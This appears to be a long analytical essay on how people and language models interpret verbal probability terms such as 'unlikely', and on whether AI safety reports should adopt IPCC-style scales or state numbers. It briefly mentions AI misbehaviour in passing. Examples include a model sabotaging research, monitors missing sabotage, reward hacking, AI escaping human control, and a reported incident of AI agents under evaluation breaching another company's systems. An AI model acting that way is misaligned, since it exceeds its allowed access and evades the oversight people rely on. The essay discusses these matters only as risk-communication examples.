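The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to say "chance" of rain only when the probability is 30%, 40% or 50%. Wallsten and colleagues asked weather forecasters to read the same word in medical sentences. On average, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained rather than broken to mean 39%, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18%. Sprains are common and such reactions are rare, and knowing this evidently influenced how the forecasters read the word, even though their employer had given it a fixed meaning.

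Readers have roughly the same base rate in mind for rain or ankle injuries, but not for a new alignment approach. If a report says there is "a chance" that a model will sabotage research, a reader who finds the idea far-fetched will probably read a lower number than a reader who expects sabotage. Each reader interprets the phrase to roughly match what they already believed, so the researcher's judgment changes neither reader's mind.

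People also disagree more about what a probability phrase means when they read it in context. Beyth-Marom, working with political forecasters, and Brun and Teigen, working with students, found that readings of most phrases varied more when the phrases appeared in context than when they appeared alone. The professionals Wark studied gave similar typical answers in and out of context, but he tried each phrase in only one sentence. The ranges in the table above come from isolated phrases, so they are probably too narrow for the same phrases in a safety report.

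People seem to take a probability phrase to mean a higher chance when the outcome is worse. Weber and Hilton found this with medical scenarios, but warned that serious illnesses are also rarer, which makes the effects of severity and base rate hard to separate. Sutherland and colleagues found no such difference among cancer patients, who responded alike to phrases about death and about illness from a blood transfusion. Harris and Corner (2011) designed experiments on environmental hazards to keep the base rate out of the comparison, and still found that people gave higher readings for worse outcomes. One possible reason is that underestimating a disaster does more harm than overestimating it, so people lean towards the higher end of a vague word's range.

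Politeness is another reason people read these words differently. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) studied how people interpret "possibly" when told by a doctor that they will possibly develop a condition. When the condition was serious, such as deafness, people more often suspected that the doctor was softening bad news, and those who suspected this put the probability higher. Readers of a company's risk report might similarly suspect that employees are being tactful about their own product.

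If a risk report calls both a brief outage and an AI takeover "unlikely", the takeover's severity should lead readers to assign it a higher probability than the outage. But nobody has ever seen a takeover, and that will lower many readers' estimates. None of these experiments shows which effect is stronger for AI catastrophe, so a writer can't tell whether a slightly milder or stronger word would bring readers closer to the intended number.

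Mullet and Rivet tested 24 French expressions in predictions about schoolchildren, and people gave them higher probabilities when the prediction was about passing a test than about failing one. So "this approach will probably work" may sound a bit more certain than "this approach will probably fail". In two studies by Budescu, Wallsten and their colleagues, listeners generally took a phrase to mean something closer to 50% than the speaker intended. For example, if a researcher says "very unlikely" to mean 2%, people will probably take it to mean more than that.

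### Which outcome a phrase points to

"There is a small chance that the monitor will miss sabotage" and "it is unlikely that the monitor will miss sabotage" could both mean 10%. But it is natural to follow the first with "so we should have a second check" and the second with "so we can go ahead".

Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun suggested that most probability phrases are either positive or negative, regardless of the number they imply, as Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) explain in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*. A positive phrase draws attention to the event happening, and a negative one to its not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality, and it affects advice. In one of Teigen and Brun's experiments, people were more willing to recommend a treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than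 when this was "quite uncertain", although both phrases suggested similar numbers.

A phrase can point readers toward an outcome yet imply a lower probability than a phrase that points them away from it. Wark's analysts most often put "some slight chance" at 10% and "unlikely" at 20%. In Kucharski's quiz, the medians were also 10% for "chances are slight" and 20% for "unlikely". A writer who changes "failure is unlikely" to "there is a slight chance of failure" would probably alarm readers more while telling them that the risk is lower.

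Direction matters again when readers hear from several experts. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) studied what people conclude when two advisors agree. When both called an event "rather likely", some listeners concluded it was "quite likely", and when both called it "rather unlikely", listeners moved down to "quite unlikely". The direction of the phrase caused the shift, whether the probability was high or low. Two researchers who each say "there is a small chance" could therefore leave a reader more worried than either would alone, while two who each say "it's unlikely" could leave the reader less worried, even if all four have 10% in mind. Some shift is reasonable if the experts have separate evidence, but the same number shouldn't produce shifts in opposite directions.

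Like words, numbers can draw attention to either the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. A 20% chance of a new pandemic sounds more alarming than an 80% chance of none. But a reader given either figure can work out the other by subtraction, which is impossible with "unlikely".

### Language models as readers and writers

Language models now help people write and summarise safety documents, so how they read probability words matters too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 11 phrases to 19 models, ten times each, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with human averages from an older synthesis of 20 studies. The models put the phrases in the same order as people and agreed almost exactly with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other phrases higher numbers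 than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51% on average and people at 37%.

The models also assign higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people do. If a model uses "unlikely" the same way when it writes, readers will think a hazard described as unlikely is less probable than the model's own estimate. The gap seemed about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

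They also checked whether each model was consistent with itself by giving it a number, asking for a word that describes it, and then asking in a separate query what number the word stands for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, the average error a model would get by answering "50" every time. Even 4.5 points is a lot for the risks that safety reports discuss, since it could turn a 2% risk into 6.5%.

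Asking models to explain their answers made most of them more consistent but increased the differences between models. It occasionally made answers much worse. One small model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it estimated how likely someone was to type the text of the question.

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while people take it to mean about 65%. The size of this gap depends on which people are asked. The median for "likely" in Kucharski's quiz was 75%, which would make the gap 5 points instead of 15. Kejriwal and colleagues also found that models' numbers often changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English.

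In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues asked models how sure a speaker was of a statement, given the phrase the speaker had used. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when the statement agreed with their own beliefs, and this bias was much larger than in people. If a critic says an approach is "likely to fail", a model's summary might therefore understate the critic's confidence when the model's own view is that the approach is sound. Anyone who uses a model to summarise experts' views should have it copy the experts' own numbers, or their exact words if they gave no numbers.

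### Why speakers choose words and listeners want numbers

People still like to express probabilities in words. Erev and Cohen found that basketball experts and students preferred to give their opinions about upcoming games in words, while the people who had to make decisions based on those opinions preferred numbers. Brun and Teigen found the same split between doctors and patients. In a survey of 442 students by Wallsten and colleagues, 65% preferred to give probabilities in words and 70% preferred to receive them as numbers.

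The survey found that 35% of those students wanted to give words and receive numbers. Roughly another third wanted numbers both ways, slightly fewer wanted words both ways, and practically nobody wanted to give numbers and receive words. Among Erev and Cohen's decision makers, 47% wanted to give words and receive numbers.

The students said that words are easier, more natural and more personal, and that numbers are more precise. Wallsten and Budescu think that speakers choose words because their opinions are vague, and that listeners want numbers because they know other people's vocabularies differ from their own. The students also tended to favour numbers when the evidence was solid or the occasion was important enough to justify the effort. Judgments about alignment approaches are usually important enough, but the evidence for them usually isn't solid. Forecasters may also prefer words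 to avoid being shown wrong, since a forecast of "high risk" can't get a bad Brier score.

Erev, Wallsten and Neal suggested that vague forecasts can help a group, because people will respond to them in different ways, which makes it more likely that some of them succeed. Their experiment supported this. Research funders might all back the same approach if they all read that it had the best odds, but they can avoid this by deliberately funding several approaches, so they don't need vague forecasts. A regulator who has to make a single decision about a model gains nothing from vagueness.

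Zimmer argued that people think better about uncertainty in words, because ordinary language for it is much older than probability theory, and reported experiments in which people who answered in words showed less bias. When Rapoport and colleagues had the same people do one of these tasks in both words and numbers, the quality of the judgments was nearly equal. In a similar test with factual statements, people were somewhat more overconfident in words, once the researchers had excluded answers in the middle of the scale. *Preference and Belief* (1991) describes an experiment in which people priced gambles about the same whether the odds came as words, numbers or pictures. But those people had first described the spinners in their own words, so the result doesn't show much about how people interpret someone else's.

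A better argument for words is that they show that a judgment is vague, while "20%" can look like a measurement. But a word doesn't show how vague the judgment is. Wallsten and Budescu point out that a numerical range such as "5% to 30%" shows both roughly where the probability lies and how imprecise the judgment is. Words can add some nuance, such as which values in the range seem most plausible, if the reader understands them as the writer does.

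Some people handle numbers badly, especially very small ones, as did the college graduates whose answers about AI risk depended so heavily on example odds. Using words instead hides this difficulty but doesn't remove it, and people who are weak with numbers can still benefit from getting them. The patients in Brun and Teigen's study, who were neither scientists nor forecasters, wanted numbers. Kent's opponents inside the intelligence agencies, whom he called the "poets", could object more convincingly that many readers are poets too and will miss careful distinctions between words however consistently the writer uses them. Kent admitted this. It is a good reason to doubt that careful wording is enough, but it doesn't justify vague wording.

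Kent wanted to reserve "possible", with no odds attached, for important events whose probability the analyst couldn't estimate at all, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility". Such a word would be useful to AI safety researchers, but readers don't take "possible" that way. Wark's respondents most often put "possibly" at 50%, and only about half of them came within 10 points of that. Some of those answers may have come from people who agreed with Kent, because Wark recorded a range of 10% to 90% as its midpoint, 50%. But respondents could also mark a phrase as having no suitable number, and too few marked "possibly" that way for it to count as indefinable. A researcher who can't estimate the chance that an approach will fail should say so in a full sentence.

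## Fixed vocabularies and numbers beside words

Kent wanted analysts to agree on what each phrase meant, so he and a colleague drew up a short scale on which "probable", for example, stood for about 75%, give or take 12 points. Several large organisations now have similar scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has defined its terms for likelihood since the 1990s. US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and their British counterparts follow a "probability yardstick" that has spread to other parts of the UK government.

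| IPCC | US ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | – | – |
| Extremely unlikely: 0–5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
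| More likely than not: over 50% | – | – |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Extremely likely: 95–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | – | – |

These terms cover only likelihood, and the IPCC and ICD 203 have separate confidence levels for the evidence behind a judgment. If everyone keeps to the same scale, panel members know what they are agreeing to, and someone can later check how often the events called "likely" happened.

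### Thresholds and bands

The IPCC's ranges overlap, and all but one of them extend to 0% or 100%. An outcome with a 97% probability is therefore extremely likely, very likely, likely and more likely than not. Most terms work as thresholds. "Likely", for example, means "at least 66%". The intelligence scales instead divide the range into bands, and normally only one term fits. The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who puts a risk at 7% has to round it up or down before choosing a term.

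The same word covers different probabilities on different scales. A 15% risk is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but only "unlikely" under the IPCC's scale. An intelligence analyst in either country would call a 60% chance "likely", but a climate scientist would not. A writer who uses one of these scales has to say which one.

Thresholds suit a writer who is sure that a probability is high but unsure how high. However, they are easy to misread. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that a reader can't easily tell whether "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins, or continues to 100%. The IPCC intends the range to reach 100%, but a reader could naturally assume that its authors would have written "very likely" if they meant anything above 90%.

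A writer also has more room to choose among thresholds. If a developer puts the chance that a safeguard will fail at 4%, the IPCC scale allows "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", and the developer can pick whichever sounds best. Two experiments in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) give some reason to worry about this. People described probabilities to strangers online in one, and academic researchers described the size of economic effects to government policymakers in the other. The senders used words strategically, to persuade. Requiring writers to use the most extreme term that applies would remove most of this freedom, but it would also turn the thresholds back into bands.

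Bands are also easier to score. Suppose a group calls 100 claims "likely" and 95 of them turn out true. On the ICD 203 scale, the group was clearly underconfident, because "likely" stops at 80%. On the IPCC scale, 95 is consistent with "likely", as is any other result from 66 upwards.

### What readers do with a table

Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and asked what probability the IPCC meant. In one of these studies, the average answer was 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely". Both averages were much closer to 50% than the official ranges of 0–33% and 66–100%, and only 10 points apart, even though two-thirds of the participants had the official numbers available.

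Readers' best estimates fell inside the official range 21% of the time when they saw only the sentence, 19% when they could also consult the table, and 30% when the numbers were printed beside the term. The team later compared the last two formats in 24 countries and 17 languages. Estimates fell inside the range 27% of the time with the table and 40% with the numbers in the sentence. People clicked on the link to the table only one time in eight.

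The table had almost no effect, and even with the better format, most readers' interpretations fell outside the range. The overlapping ranges may be part of the reason, and readers' existing opinions may be another. Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations varied with political ideology and beliefs about climate change, and something similar will probably happen when people with strong views on AI read about its risks.

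The probability ranges in ICD 203 don't overlap. Wintle and colleagues tested its terms on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences. A second could click through to the table, and a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term. A fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

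The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the total distance the two ranges cover. If a participant takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the score is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
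| --- | --- | --- |
| Term only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link to the table opened it, and those who did typically consulted it for two of the eight sentences. About as many people used the mouse-over range, and they consulted it more often. Among people who looked at least once, the overlap rises to 44% for the table and 49% for the mouse-over, still far below the 66% for brackets.

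Brackets reduced the spread of answers most for "very unlikely" and "very likely". Over the whole experiment, people's interpretations varied much more for the negative terms, with a standard deviation in their best estimates of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Safety reports mostly describe failures and call them unlikely, so they depend on the terms that readers interpret least consistently.

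Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that the scoring penalized people for being more precise than the scale. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is entirely inside the official 55–80%, but scores only 10/25, or 40%. Mandel and Irwin reanalyzed the data by measuring how much of each person's own range lay inside the official one. Agreement was higher by this measure in every format, and brackets still did best.

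### Numbers without words

If ranges in brackets help so much, the word may not be needed. Mandel and Irwin also tested this, with 1,202 people in the United States and Canada, using NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants saw the table and then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive (or die). Others saw the same word with its range, or only the range.

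Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of those given only the word made a best estimate inside NATO's range, compared with 69% of those given the word with its range and 69% of those given only the range. People given only the word gave median answers close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they had just seen a table that put the two words on opposite sides of 50%. Nearly a quarter of them answered exactly 50%, compared with about 6% of those given the word with its range and 3% of those given only the range.

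Some of these people may have meant "I don't know". About one in nine of those who got only the word put their lowest, highest and best estimates all at or right next to 50%, as if they couldn't turn the word into a number. They weren't noticeably worse with numbers than the others. Almost nobody did this when given a range, with or without the word.

The wording of the forecast may have made the problem look worse than it is. "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive" mentions a half, and readers with no other number to go on could easily repeat it. Wintle's participants, who read more ordinary sentences, gave averages of 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely" across the four formats. But the same formats worked in both experiments, and in both, a table that readers had to look up was a poor substitute for a number in the sentence. In the NATO experiment, even people who chose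 to look at the table again just before answering did worse with the word than people who saw the number in the sentence.

Readers who would never open a table will still see a number in the sentence, and those who would otherwise have said "50%" can give a better estimate. The number also leaves readers less room to interpret a vague word to fit what they already believe. Even with the range on screen, about 3 in 10 people in the NATO experiment still gave a best estimate outside it.

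Adding a word to the number did not improve agreement, and it can do harm. Knapp and colleagues told people about the side effects of a cancer treatment, using either the word "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" or the number alone. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that saw the word overestimated it by far more.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do. A researcher can instead state a recommendation openly in a separate sentence, such as "we would not rely on this monitor alone". The same experiments gave little support to the idea that numbers make a forecaster more credible. When a forecaster had given an event a low probability, numbers helped credibility more if the event happened, and words helped more if it didn't. For high probabilities, the format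 made no difference.

A range in brackets can also mislead in a way that neither overlap score would detect. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word, so it would be the same whether the researcher's estimate was 57% or 79%, but a reader could easily take it for the researcher's margin of uncertainty. It is better to give the estimate itself, as in "likely (about 70%)", or the researcher's own range if there is one. The format of the range also matters. Harris and colleagues found that readers shifted "unlikely" less towards the middle of the probability scale when its range appeared as "0–33%" than when it appeared as "<33%".

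### The proposal to use the IPCC's terms in AI safety

In 2024 a contributor to an online forum on AI safety proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's scale, with all ten terms and ranges unchanged, mainly for position papers and writing aimed at the public. The contributor argued that AI safety is in the position climate science was in. The field is controversial, it has to discuss probabilities with people who aren't used to them, and much of the disagreement comes from honest confusion. The IPCC's terms have been used for thirty years in a hostile environment, and if the field is going to settle on a standard, an existing one is the obvious choice.

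One reader replied that it would be simpler to put the number in brackets after the word each time, so that nobody has to learn or explain a convention. The reader guessed that hardly anyone who reads AI safety papers would know the convention. The proposer largely agreed, saying that the number alone is usually best and that the scale was for cases where a writer finds words more natural.

The experiments mostly support the reader who preferred numbers in brackets. A convention for the whole field would work like the IPCC's table, which few people opened and which barely helped those who had it. Specialists might learn the terms over time, although US weather forecasters, who have an official meaning for "chance", still read it differently in medical sentences. A shared scale would probably help writers more, by making them decide which range they mean.

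Another reader brought up the UK yardstick, whose ranges don't overlap and which British officials already know. The proposer preferred thresholds for talking about risk, because researchers more often want to say that something is at least 66% likely than that it is between, say, 56% and 70%, and for a range they could just give the numbers. Thresholds suit safety claims in particular, because someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know that the risk is at most some figure, and the IPCC's low terms set an upper limit.

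The trouble is that the lowest limit is 1%. The proposer raised this as the strongest objection to the scale, since AI safety sometimes deals with much smaller risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 100 risk and a 1 in 100,000 risk. Suppose a failure would do $10 trillion of damage, and a precaution that costs $1 billion would prevent it:

| Chance of failure | Expected damage | Is the precaution worth $1 billion? |
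| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | Yes, a hundred times over |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | It just breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | No, it costs ten times too much |

A regulator who hears that the failure is "exceptionally unlikely" can't tell whether to require the precaution. Adding "(0–1%)" doesn't help, because the probability at which the precaution becomes worthwhile is well inside that range. Within that range, if 50 models each have an independent 1 in 100 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39%, but if each risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 0.05%.

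The other scales are no better. The lowest British term goes up to 5%, and ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%. People also read its lowest term, "almost no chance", as more probable than its official 1–5%. The field could invent more terms, but readers would have to remember which term meant which power of ten. The proposer suggested that numbers become more important at these extremes, which seems right. "At most 1 in 10,000" takes no more words than "exceptionally unlikely, on the IPCC scale", though it requires much more evidence.

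If AI safety researchers want a scale for ordinary probabilities, they could base it on how their readers already use the words. Ho and colleagues did this with intelligence analysts, and Wintle and colleagues with the public. They asked people for the number that best fits each term, then set the boundary between neighbouring terms at the number people chose equally often for both. Wintle's participants already agreed almost perfectly with ICD 203 on "roughly even chance", but less well on "unlikely" and "likely". Readers have less to unlearn with scales made this way, and Ho and colleagues found that theirs produced better agreement than the existing ones. These scales would still need testing on people who read about AI, and wouldn't help with tiny risks.

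### The international reports on AI

AI now has international assessments like the IPCC's, but they haven't adopted its way of stating likelihood in the places a policymaker would look first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors, defines no terms for likelihood in its opening account of scope and method. Its executive summary calls it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes cover nearly every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to about 100%, but a reader can't tell whether dramatic acceleration has a 5% or an 80% chance. The same summary expresses the hope that institutions will act on risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood", which requires some estimate of how likely those risks are.

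Bengio's foreword mentions a different remedy. The team drew on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers with the range of possible outcomes. Readers use tables of terms badly, so numerical forecasts on well-defined questions are probably more useful than an IPCC-style vocabulary would have been. They are also better suited to the hardest topic, which is how likely AI systems are to escape human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, notes the warning that experts' views on this vary widely. If some experts say 2% and others 50%, no single term on any of the scales fits them all, except perhaps one too broad to be useful.

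The preliminary report by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has no likelihood scale in its introduction or executive summary either. The panel warns in the summary that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Most people in Kucharski's quiz took the similar phrase "might happen" to mean a probability between 15% and 60%. That would be an extraordinary risk of catastrophe, but the panel may have meant only that catastrophe isn't ruled out. Companies' risk reports also contain undefined terms like this.

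In September the panel published a brief about an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that the brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control, and doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This careful wording discourages readers from taking "we don't predict it" to mean "it won't happen", but it is compatible with a risk of 1% or 40%. The members may not know which of these their colleagues have in mind, as happened on Kent's Board. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the panel's page for the *Preliminary Report*. Before agreeing on the wording, the members could each write down a probability.

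## Probability and the strength of the evidence behind it

Two panel members could both write down 50% based on very different evidence. One might have seen a method work on about half of a hundred models, while the other might know nothing about the method and have no reason to favor either outcome. Intelligence agencies call the strength of the evidence behind a probability "analytic confidence".

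In 1921, John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, he wrote, but either way it adds weight, giving the conclusion a more substantial basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts weight with the balance of the evidence, which is how strongly the evidence favours one side.

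### Two people who both say 50%

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a fix for reward hacking will work on its next model. A veteran has seen the fix work on 50 of 100 similar models, and a newcomer has seen no trials at all. Before any trials, both thought that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. For someone who starts from there, the probability that the fix works on the next model is

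(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

This is 51/102 for the veteran and 1/2 for the newcomer, so both say 50%. But the veteran is fairly sure the success rate is near 50% (the standard deviation is 5 percentage points), while the newcomer thinks it could be anything (the standard deviation is 29 percentage points). They now watch the same new trials.

| | Veteran | Newcomer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new trials | 50% | 50% |
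| After one success | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| After nine successes in ten trials | 53.6% | 83.3% |

The difference also determines how much they should pay for research. Suppose the fix costs £600,000 to use and saves £1 million if it works. At a 50% chance of success, neither would use it. One more trial is worth nothing to the veteran, who won't use the fix whatever the result. The newcomer would use it if the trial succeeded, with an expected gain of about £67,000 (two-thirds of £1 million, minus the cost). The newcomer sees a 50% chance of that result, so the trial is worth about £33,000 to them.

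The difference matters for claims about several models even if nobody runs another trial. Before the new trials, the veteran puts the chance that the fix works on all of the next ten models at 0.15%. The newcomer puts it at 9%, because the fix may be one that nearly always works, and gives the same chance that it fails on all ten. A reader who knows only the 50% might multiply ten 50% chances together and get 0.1%, which is roughly right for the veteran but about 90 times too low for the newcomer.

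The veteran's record deserves this much weight only if the next model resembles the earlier ones. If it doesn't, the veteran should respond to new trials more like the newcomer does.

### Confidence levels in climate and intelligence reports

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules for stating the strength of evidence. IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings, they can choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". More evidence and more agreement mean more confidence, but there is no fixed formula, and readers shouldn't interpret the level as a probability.

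Authors' options depend on where the finding falls in the grid. They can give a confidence level or a probability when evidence is robust and agreement is high, but should give only the evidence and agreement ratings when evidence is limited and agreement is low. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so the newcomer couldn't use the phrase. If a probability appears without a confidence level, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

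Many findings combine the two scales. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, gives the example of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC had high confidence that the warming was "likely" between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C. The IPCC could reasonably have had more confidence in a vaguer claim, such as that warming above 6°C was merely "unlikely".

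The system has not been easy to apply. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three later IPCC reports, notes that the rules had not changed since 2010, even though critics found that authors applied them inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales were unclear. Agreement among experts is also an unreliable sign of strong evidence when they all rely on the same few papers, as they may in a field as young as AI safety.

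American intelligence analysts also have to explain both quantities. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), requires them to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. It forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which the IPCC allows. An AI developer following the rule might write: "The monitor will probably miss some sabotage. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have tested the monitor on only two models."

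The rule exists because senior officials complained that confidence statements were confusing, according to a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), whose information runs to April 2019. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, told analysts preparing the most prominent reports to separate confidence statements from probabilities. The rule became part of ICD 203 in 2015, but the confusion continued. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried a similar separation in 1976, with percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources, but later dropped it.

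The usual confidence levels are high, moderate and low, but ICD 203 doesn't define them. The National Intelligence University found that most agencies used these three levels, but with different criteria. All of them emphasized the quality of the sources most. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to settle on "moderate" for most reports, so readers learn very little from the label.

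### What "low confidence" can mean

The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to say that something will "almost certainly" happen and then claim low confidence in that judgment, but CIA director Michael Hayden did something very similar in 2007. He told President George W. Bush he was virtually certain that a reactor in Syria belonged to a weapons programme, but reported low confidence because the CIA couldn't find the other parts of the programme. Bush decided not to bomb the reactor, because his policy required an imminent threat and low confidence made that hard to justify.

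Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that people can be nearly certain without much evidence about the case in front of them. For example, a doctor may think a patient almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease because few people have it. Similarly, a researcher may think an untested idea almost certainly won't control superintelligence because most ideas fail. It makes sense to be this confident with so little evidence, but readers need to know that the researcher's estimate comes from a base rate, not from tests of the idea.

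Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that "confidence" mixes up three different things:

- *Reliability of the evidence* is how far the judgment rests on evidence about the case, as opposed to what the person already assumed.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely well-informed people could differ about the probability.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much the person expects the estimate to change with the study that time and money allow. Someone who expects little change has more confidence in this sense.

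The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why it helps to assess the parts of uncertainty separately. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell said the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more intelligence in autumn 2010, but by spring 2011 the analysts had no practical way left to get it, and waiting risked losing the target. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major part of the uncertainty that had changed was responsiveness, or how much new information was likely to shift the estimate, and this change decided the timing of the raid.

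Some questions score badly on the first two counts but are not very responsive. Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples include the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030, where there is little reliable evidence and reasonable people disagree, but more study probably won't change many minds. Claims about controlling superintelligence may be similar. The newcomer can learn a lot from ten trials because there are models to run them on, but nobody can run a trial on a superintelligence yet.

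In their first experiment, 223 officers and officials at the US National War College read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a possible terrorist plot. In the rescue scenario, for example, analysts gave either a 60% or a 75% chance that the hostages were in a building. The researchers also varied whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, disagreed with each other, or expected their assessment to change with more investigation. All of these details affected the participants' answers. Their effects on support for action were statistically significant, except for the reliability of the evidence, which narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06).

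Responsiveness had its largest effect on whether people wanted to wait. This table shows how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision makers should gather more information first:

| | More study could change the assessment | More study wouldn't change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The 5.01 is surprising because waiting seems pointless if nothing will be learned. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the participants followed a sensible two-step rule, asking first whether waiting would help and then whether the analysts agreed. A less flattering explanation is that disagreement makes people uncomfortable about acting even when they can't resolve it. An AI developer whose experts disagree could similarly want to run another round of tests that won't settle anything.

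In the second experiment, they asked 1,000 people online for political forecasts, such as the chance that Hillary Clinton would win the presidency. For each forecast, people rated whether they could defend it with reliable information, whether reasonable people could disagree, and whether more study could change their answer. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. The differences weren't just noise, because the pattern of ratings tended to depend on the question. For example, people thought the Clinton forecast had plenty of evidence behind it and was unlikely to change, but was unusually open to disagreement.

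These people had no special training, so AI safety researchers could presumably make the same distinctions. But the experiments don't show whether the ratings were accurate. To find out, someone would have to give people new information and see whether the forecasts they had rated as changeable shifted more than the others.

### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks a probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Lohn then asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

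Lohn gives three answers. *Belief* measures the evidence for an outcome. You have seen a star on one of the six sides, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the evidence against the outcome. You have seen two sides without a star, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. To give a *probability*, you could assume that the unseen sides are like the seen ones, a third of which have stars, and say 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ because you haven't seen the other three sides. If you had, all three answers would be the same.

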